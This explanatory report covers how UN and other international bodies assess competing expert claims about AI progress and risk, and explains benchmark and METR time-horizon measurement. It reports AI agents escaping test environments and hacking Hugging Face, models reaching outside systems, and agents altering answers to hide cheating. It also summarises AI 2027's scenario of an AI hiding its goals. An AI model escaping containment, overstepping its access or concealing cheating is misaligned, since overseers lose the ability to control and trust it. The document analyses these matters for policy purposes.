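# How international bodies should assess competing expert claims about the pace and risks of AI

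## Which international bodies must judge claims about AI, and what do they decide?

Governments now discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in several international forums, most of them connected with the United Nations. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In these forums, scientists, company executives and officials make claims about the pace, dangers and benefits of AI. The claims often contradict one another, and most of the people who hear them cannot check them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed that February, wrote in its first report that most countries, including many rich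 ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

States have begun to set up expert bodies to evaluate claims about AI, as they did earlier for climate change and the ozone layer. Measuring what AI systems do, assessing what the measurements show as a whole, and deciding how to act are separate jobs, but people often treat them as one. Following a single claim from start to finish makes it easier to see where each job ends.

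### From a test result to a government decision

One claim is that AI agents will soon do weeks of human work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to plan and act towards a goal with little human direction. The claim is based on a test in which researchers record how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks. They then give the same tasks to an agent and find the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks like this that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Many benchmarks look more like exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of 2,500 very hard questions. Researchers repeat the software test on each new frontier model to measure the trend. According to a study that the Scientific Panel cites, the task length that agents complete about half the time doubles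 every four to seven months.

The only measurements are of past performance on certain software tasks, so the claim "weeks of work, soon" depends on extrapolation. Suppose an agent can manage a task that takes a programmer one eight-hour day. A forty-hour week is five times as long, or about 2.3 doublings, so the agent would get there in a little over nine months at the faster rate and about sixteen at the slower rate. It would reach a month of work (twenty days, or 4.3 doublings) in roughly 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower. "Soon" could therefore mean anything from about nine months to two and a half years even if the trend continues, and past results alone cannot show whether it will.

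An expert body next produces a scientific assessment, an organised judgement of what existing research shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. The assessors ask how widely each result applies and compare it with other evidence, usually without rerunning the tests. The Scientific Panel wrote that if the rate of improvement continues, agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". The popular version drops the condition and the word "programmers", which turns a conditional forecast about software into an unconditional one about work in general. The Panel also listed complex, multi-step projects among the things at which AI systems still fall short, which is a little hard to reconcile with a forecast of weeks-long tasks.

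An assessment can also point out that even a firm answer about what agents can do would not establish what happens to the people who do that work now. Elsewhere in its report, the Panel noted that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

Governments then have to decide what to do. A labour ministry may consider paying for retraining, a regulator may consider requiring tests before a company releases a model, and a foreign ministry has to tell its delegation how to vote. No assessment settles these questions, because they also depend on money, law and which mistake a country would rather make. A country that earns part of its income from programming services and a country that cannot find enough programmers could both fully accept the Panel's report and still choose opposite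 policies.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the same distinction when he helped launch the report in July 2026. "The science is here," he said, and "What we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). He also told governments not to wait, which he may do as a political official but the General Assembly's rules do not allow the Panel to do.

### What each body can do

Six bodies matter most for the claims that follow, and their powers differ a great deal.

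| Body | Who takes part | What it does about AI | Can it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Adopts resolutions, creates expert bodies and appoints their members | No, its resolutions on AI are recommendations |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Decides whether a situation threatens international peace | Yes, all UN members |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses existing research | No |
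| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Discusses cooperation and hears the Panel's annual report | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under one chair | Assesses research on general-purpose AI | No |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 38 mostly high-income states | Issues principles and collects data on AI incidents | Its AI principles are a recommendation |

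Only the Security Council can order every UN member to act. Members agree in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII. It is still unclear when an AI system would count as such a threat. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation, lists this as one of five gaps. Another is the Council's lack of structured access to technical expertise on AI.

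Even so, on 23 September 2026 the Council held what the Center on International Cooperation describes as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Executives of three leading AI companies briefed it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Their claims did not have to undergo a scientific assessment first. The body with the greatest power to decide therefore heard directly from the kind of companies that test their own models and, as the Scientific Panel noted, largely design the safety tests too.

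The Council might not use that power, because any of its five permanent members can veto a binding decision. The Center on International Cooperation thinks they agree too little even to create a new subsidiary body or add an agenda item on AI.

The UN General Assembly includes every member state but cannot bind any of them on AI. It can set up bodies and start negotiations on a treaty, which then binds the states that ratify it. In late November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together over non-military uses of AI in development. It goes to the full Assembly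 in December, but passing it would not require any state to change its laws.

The International AI Safety Report began outside the UN, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Because of this overlap, delegates should be careful about treating agreement between the two assessments as independent confirmation.

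The OECD also tracks AI incidents in a database, which the Scientific Panel mentions alongside a similar one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The OECD's 2019 AI principles describe what its members consider good policy, and governments decide how to apply them.

Most binding rules on AI come from national legislatures and the European Union, which will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. For most purposes, the international bodies listed here supply evidence and pressure, while national and EU lawmakers make the decisions that change how companies behave.

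### What resolution 79/325 allows

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue share an origin. An advisory body convened by Guterres spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a factual basis (Minkara, 2026). States took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted in 2024. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

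Under the resolution, the Panel writes one summary report a year, and adds thematic briefs on particular questions when it thinks them necessary. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs meet the full Assembly up to twice a year to describe the work and hear views. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research. The resolution does not give it a laboratory or the power to demand data from companies.

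The briefs matter because AI can change a lot in a year. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the episode in a brief that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the event.

The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary of what they heard. For the second meeting, the co-chairs must also consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres set a higher aim when he opened the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. He said that the Panel would supply the evidence and that "The Dialogue must now give the world direction",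 according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The co-chairs' summary can suggest a direction, but no government signs it, so it cannot compel governments to act.

The Assembly also restricted both bodies to the non-military domain, so claims about AI in targeting or nuclear command go to the Assembly's separate discussions of military AI or to the Security Council. This boundary can be hard to apply. An agent that breaks into a computer network during a company's test falls on the civilian side, while the same agent used by an army does not, even though the technical evidence about what it can do is identical. Guterres acknowledged in Geneva that AI "does not respect that line".

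The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Scientific Panel describes itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Panel may therefore write that methods for testing AI agents are underdeveloped, and may set out what different responses would cost or achieve, but it may not tell governments to license frontier models. The rule is meant to let states with opposed policies use the same document. The Panel sometimes comes close to prescribing policy. It wrote that "Proactive investment is needed" for languages and cultures that current AI systems serve badly, which is hard to read as anything but mild advice. It also wrote that a global fund proposed by Guterres "may help", which only reports a possible effect.

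The Panel was created quietly, but the choice of its members was contested. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American delegate objected that the Panel exceeds the UN's mandate. The Panel includes two American professors, and all 40 members serve until February 2029.

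The wide margin is a poor guide to which states can act on the Panel's findings. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the Scientific Panel's own figures, so its government has the most direct authority over frontier developers. That government is on record against the Panel, which is supposed to inform everyone.

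### The call for a framework within a year

Until late 2026, governments could treat the Panel's work as background reading. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on them to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, 2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

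The call obliges nobody to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. But such a framework would force states to take positions on claims they have so far been able to leave open. To agree on a common test for frontier models, they need some view of what those models will be able to do when the test comes into use, and to decide how strict a safeguard should be, they need some view of how likely the harm is. The trend in software tasks illustrates the difficulty. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in the year that Guterres proposed, but if it doubles every seven months, it will grow a little more than threefold. Negotiators who assume the wrong rate could finish on time with rules that are already out of date.

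They will also have little new evidence from the Panel. Its next annual report goes to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and no other annual report is due before the year ends in November. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and they may decide then whether the Panel's mandate continues.

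## What do the experts and governments disagree about?

Experts have five different disputes about AI, and research can settle only some of them. When two experts contradict each other, it helps negotiators starting work on a risk framework to work out first which dispute is involved.

| Subject of the dispute | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Did an AI agent break out of its test environment? | Computer logs, repeated tests, inspection by outsiders |
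| Extrapolation | Will the length of task that agents can manage keep doubling? | Time, and until then dated forecasts and study of what drives the trend |
| Mechanism | By what steps would an AI system escape control, or a discovery become a cure? | Experiments on each step, and real incidents |
| Meaning of words | Has anyone built "AGI"? | An agreed definition, or a test that replaces the word |
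| Values | How much benefit should people give up to lower a small chance of catastrophe? | No evidence can, so states have to negotiate or vote |

A single sentence can contain all five disputes. One example is "AGI by 2030 would be a catastrophe," where AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Someone who says this relies on test results, extends a trend, assumes some route from capable machines to disaster, uses a term (AGI) with no agreed definition, and judges that the losses would outweigh the gains. An expert who rejects the claim may object to only one of these.

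### What briefers told the Security Council

Speakers at the Security Council have a few minutes to address an audience of diplomats, so they tend to mix the disputes together. For example, people often present Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as opposites on how fast AI will advance.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefed the UN Security Council in December 2024. He said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk and that current systems "cannot really reason or plan", according to the official record, *9821st meeting* (2024). But he also had no doubt that AI would one day surpass human intellectual abilities, and he spoke of superintelligent systems "over the next decade or two". Nine months later, Bengio told the Council that if past trends continued, AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years, according to the transcript in the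 United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Bengio's range of 2030 to 2035 overlaps with LeCun's, which is some time before about 2044.

LeCun and Bengio disagree mainly about how AI could be kept under control. LeCun expects superintelligent systems to "remain under our control" because guardrails will shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape a person's. Bengio told the Council that scientists do not know how to design AI that always follows instructions and harms nobody. LeCun supported his view with an analogy, while Bengio cited the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, and an OpenAI study which found that current designs cannot avoid making things up.

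Events have since tested part of this disagreement. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Hugging Face's forensic count. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. In September 2026, Bengio told the Council that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. These are claims about data, so anyone with the logs can check them, and Bengio said that independent experts had done so.

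The break-in is strong evidence that the guardrails on those systems were not inviolable, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI cannot plan. But LeCun was describing the systems of 2024, and he expected controllable systems to have a very different design, so his prediction about them is still unresolved. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", but a break-in at one company does not establish this for the catastrophic dangers, because several more steps lie between stealing data and a disaster for humanity.

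Experts already disagreed over words at the Council's first AI debate, in July 2023. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that existing AI had no real understanding and was "therefore not truly intelligent", but also that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). These claims are consistent because, on Zeng's account, a system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death is. LeCun started from nearly the same premise, that AI does not understand the real world, but concluded that the danger was low. A body concerned with harm therefore does not need to settle whether AI "truly" understands.

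Zeng gave little support for the extinction claim. He said nobody had found a way to protect people from such exploitation, but that doesn't explain how extinction would happen or how likely it is. He also proposed a Council working group on AI. More than three years later, on 18 November 2026, an informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

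Some briefers mostly complained that there was too little data to debate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 2023 meeting that AI was open to misuse and hard to predict, and that no standards existed for testing frontier models, which left companies knowing more than governments. He based his forecast of more powerful systems on the previous ten years, when techniques once used to teach a program to play Space Invaders led to programs that beat military pilots in simulated combat. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke alongside LeCun, said that much remained unknown about the scale and effects of bias, disinformation and misuse.

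Li also wanted large public investment, because a few companies and countries hold most of the computing power and data. Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, focused her 2025 briefing on access. She said that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English, which researchers can measure. She also argued that the field had put too much of its money into scaling, the practice of building ever larger systems with more data and computing power, when breakthroughs rarely come from "staying in the same lane". If she is right, past gains from scaling are a poor guide to the future, and progress could be faster or slower than they suggest. Neither she nor Li denied the dangers that Bengio listed, which included concentration of power. They ranked the problems differently, and researchers cannot determine by measurement which ranking is correct.

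Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council on 23 September 2026. All four said that AI's rapid development brings risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. None of them shares LeCun's outlook, so the apparent consensus may reflect who was invited more than any change of mind among scientists.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio told the same meeting that the companies had "no convincing technical solutions". If Bengio is right, Altman's rule would seem to stop his own company from building these systems. Either they disagree about the evidence or they mean different things by "strong", and a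 delegate could usefully have asked which. Both asked for shared reporting of AI incidents, which would help with disputes about data. Bengio also asked for a common definition of an incident, which would help with disputes about terms.

Amodei warned of AI-made biological weapons and of AI advancing faster than its developers can control. He also described a benefit, a molecular machine that Anthropic had announced and that could become a gene-editing tool, though this too would take many steps.

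At the open debate on 24 November 2026, Guterres named three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-made falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between states. According to Xinhua, he said that falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation. LeCun had told the Council two years earlier that predictions of a flood of AI disinformation were "clearly" overblown. Both could be right, because the amount of false material in circulation is different from its effect on the people who see it, and researchers would have to measure the two separately.

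### Two worked-out positions

Short statements leave out most of an argument. Two long works from April 2025 set out opposite expectations in enough detail to compare.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI agents to do AI research. At first the agents make its work on algorithms about 50% faster. Each generation helps build a better one, and by the autumn of 2027 the company is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its best system has goals that nobody intended, and hides them. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain and the US government press on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and build a system whose reasoning they can read, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

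The year in the title was never a firm prediction, and several of the authors already thought a later date more likely. In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than its earlier model had. The date moved mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

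Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They separate three steps that people often conflate: inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. The last step is slow because firms have to reorganise their work, staff have to learn to use the products, and regulators rightly demand proof of safety in fields such as medicine. Factories took some forty years to gain much from electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and workflows. On this view, society has time to adapt, and most people's jobs will come to involve directing and checking AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers,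 which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Proponents of the view that AI is a "normal technology" later explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025, members of this camp and the *AI 2027* camp published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system as good as people at almost all mental work, and that such a system would not be normal at all if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue its developers' intended goals, and that companies should be more open about what they build. Part of the original disagreement had therefore been about what "AI" referred to.

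Three cruxes remain. A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind about the larger dispute.

The most important disagreement is whether AI that does AI research would make progress much faster, or whether slow experiments, scarce computing power and the need for real-world feedback would hold it back. The best evidence would be records of how quickly research projects move inside AI companies before and after they hand work to AI agents, but the companies own those records.

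Experts also disagree about whether slow adoption protects anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor have good historical evidence that businesses change slowly, but it does not apply to the decisive events in *AI 2027*, which take place inside one company that adopts its own product at once. The word "spread" also confuses the dispute. UN News, in its key facts for the November debate, which Global Issues republished, stated that AI and other new technologies spread globally "within months, not decades". Guterres had told the Council in 2023 that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If "spread" means that people have tried a product, months is right. Narayanan and Kapoor are referring to the reorganisation of work when they say decades, so the two claims do not conflict.

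The last disagreement is over whether ordinary safeguards, such as limited permissions, audits and human approval, can control a system more capable than the people who run it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a combination of these safeguards can, partly because they doubt that intelligence alone gives a system much power. *AI 2027* predicts that such a system would get around them. Incidents like the one in July 2026 provide direct evidence on this question, as do experiments in which testers give a model both a motive and a chance to evade its monitors.

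### What happened when two camps tried to persuade each other

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tested whether prolonged discussion would bring the camps closer together. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Of the 22 participants, the worried half were specialists in AI or its risks, and the sceptical half were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, debated them and revised their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

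The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Weighing the effects of a yes and a no by their likelihood, the researchers calculated that the answer would close about one percentage point of a gap of roughly twenty. A clear "yes" could move people further than this average suggests, and the July 2026 break-in bears on part of the question. Even so, a delegation that expects the next incident to bring the experts into agreement will probably be disappointed.

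The reason seems to be that the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after the next few years, and about how much weight to give a theoretical argument when there is no comparable historical case. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and counted a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the gap on the original question came from its date and its definition of disaster.

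The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the percentages don't show how common either view is. The debates also took place before AI agents could do much. Still, the participants were informed, paid to engage and willing to listen, and the organizers of most diplomatic meetings can't guarantee all three.

### Official positions

Governments' statements also mix factual claims with policy, and a body can take them apart in the same way.

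The United States rejects international governance of AI. When it voted against the Scientific Panel, its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, cited the UN's mandate and also said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century, according to Desmarais. This second objection rests on two factual claims. The forecast that AI will be important for competition is plausible, but the claim that the panel would stifle anything is weak, because the panel can only summarise research.

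Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further at the Security Council that September. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he said worries about controlling AI are "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global governance. He did not say the worries were unfounded, so further proof that agents disobey instructions may not change the American position. Evidence on other questions might matter more, such as what a common safety test would cost developers, or whether one country's rules can contain an agent that crosses borders in seconds.

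*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (the runaway self-improvement that *AI 2027* describes) could threaten human survival. The warning about current models is a claim about data, and the incidents of 2026 support it. The warning about human survival depends on an extrapolation and a mechanism, and the word "could" leaves its probability open. An essay in a party journal shows which ideas the leadership allows into its official debate, but it does not commit the government to a policy.

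ABC News reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told the Council in September that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He also warned against "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Promoting these models fits awkwardly with the *Qiushi* essay. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so if frontier models really are slipping their constraints, releasing them openly makes the problem harder to contain. It would be worth asking China whether it has an answer, for instance that outsiders can inspect open models and find their faults.

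The British position relies most heavily on a forecast. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). How near it is depends on the trend and on what counts as "without human direction". A company whose agents write most of its code while staff choose the goals might or might not qualify. Burnham proposed that nations agree that humans must always keep control, through a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. A state could support all of that and still think the tipping point is decades away. The British government also relies on what the companies say about themselves. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council in September, "We cannot ignore them because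 they are right." He was assuming what an assessment is supposed to find out.

Governments that agree on the facts can still disagree on policy. Alexander Lepkin, Russia's deputy representative, told the same meeting that reducing the risks starts with human control over AI, which is close to Burnham's starting point. But he wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, and concluded that the Council should take up the subject. Kratsios warned there against any "drift toward global governance". Yet the United States and China made progress that week on a narrow deal about AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

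## How can a claim about the pace of AI progress be tested?

Burnham's tipping point, Bengio's forecast of five to ten years and Guterres's call for a framework within a year all depend on how fast AI is improving. Checking a claim about speed requires measuring the same quantity at two dates, but AI ability has no natural unit. Researchers therefore use substitutes, mainly the share of test questions a model gets right, its position on a statistical scale, and the length of the tasks it can finish. Each substitute measures something narrow fairly well, but the results can mislead when people quote them as if they settled a broader question.

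### Single benchmarks

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began the evidence in its July 2026 report with scores on three benchmarks. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

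These figures are good evidence that models have become better at hard questions with known answers, but poor evidence of how much better, partly because of how people build the tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best models of the time. This favoured questions that those models got wrong, so scores start near zero whatever the models can do elsewhere, and part of the steep rise that follows comes from the selection.

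Near 100%, benchmark scores understate progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates a very good model from a better one. A model that moves from 95% to 97.5% on GPQA Diamond gains only 2.5 points but makes half as many mistakes. A chart of scores would show progress stalling even as the error rate kept falling. The Panel wrote that a growing number of benchmarks are saturated, so a curve that flattens near 100% is not evidence of a slowdown.

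### Forty benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, tries to follow progress after individual tests wear out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The score that a model should get is then

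score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the values until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible.

Overlap between the tests given to different models makes it possible to place the models on the same scale. Suppose an old model scored 90% on test A and 20% on test B, while a new model scored 85% on test B and 30% on test C. We can compare the two without running the old model on test C, because both have scores on test B.

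There is a reasonable case for combining benchmark results into a single index. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Between benchmarks from different categories, it was still 0.68. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on others. But these benchmarks cover only a small fraction of the world's languages, so a model could score higher on the index while hardly improving in most languages.

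The Panel reproduced Epoch AI's finding that the best models gained 8.1 index points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as many. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that any claim about how much progress has sped up needs a unit that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Nobody has such a unit for AI. The index can still rank the models, but the claim that progress is "twice as fast" may be wrong, because the apparent acceleration could arise if points are easier to gain higher on the scale. Epoch AI also cautions that its method looks for a single date when the trend changes, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

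A practical way to test a claimed acceleration is to look for it in other units. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) uses revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt a product, and much of the change comes from the growing share of one fast-growing company, Anthropic. It is still a fairly independent check, because customers don't pay for benchmark points.

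### How METR measures a time horizon

The claim that AI agents will soon do weeks of work rests on their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, explains how to measure this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

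1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the agent. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
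3. Researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b), where L is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is the steepness of the curve.
4. They read off the 50% point, which is h, and the 80% point, which is h divided by 4^(1/b).
5. They repeat this for successive frontier models and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope gives the doubling time d in h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/d), where h0 is the horizon at the start and t is the time since then.

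Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
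| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a large improvement over its predecessor from three months earlier, with the task length rising from 4.9 hours to 12. At 80% success, the gain was only 21 minutes, and the ranges overlap heavily. Extending the same fitted curve to 95% success would give a task length of only about five minutes. METR does not publish figures for success rates that high because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Still, for a ministry that wants to hand over work without checking it, the relevant figure is far below the headline one.

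A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though people also misread it as the time an agent spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks that they complete. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge that makes a regular employee quick, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

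### What happens when someone extends the line

The Panel's chart of METR's results shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. Over 24 months, the slower rate gives 3.6 doublings (24/6.6), or roughly 12-fold growth, and the faster rate gives 5.2 doublings (24/4.6), or roughly 37-fold growth. A starting figure of 12 hours would grow to about 150 hours at the slower rate, a little under four working weeks, and to about 450 hours at the faster rate, or eleven working weeks.

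The two forecasts differ by a factor of three, but the error range on the starting point is larger. Claude Opus 4.6 might have a horizon anywhere from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a factor of more than eleven. That range equals about 16 months of progress at the faster rate, so two forecasters who agree on the trend can still disagree by more than a year about when agents will reach a given level. Fitting one line through many models reduces this error but cannot remove a flaw that affects all the long tasks.

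The doubling time has an error range too. Metavert reports METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. Over two years, that range implies between 25-fold and 130-fold growth. The choice of tasks matters about as much. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 but kept the same method, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the old figure implies about 21-fold growth and the new one about 48-fold.

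Long tasks are scarce because each one requires paying a professional for days of work. The January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier set, argued that somewhat shorter tasks were also scarce. With only 14 in the range that mattered for the models of the time, one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a good deal. It also argued that AI companies train their models on exactly the skills METR tests, so the trend may not carry over to other work. METR's follow-up research partly answers this second point because it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

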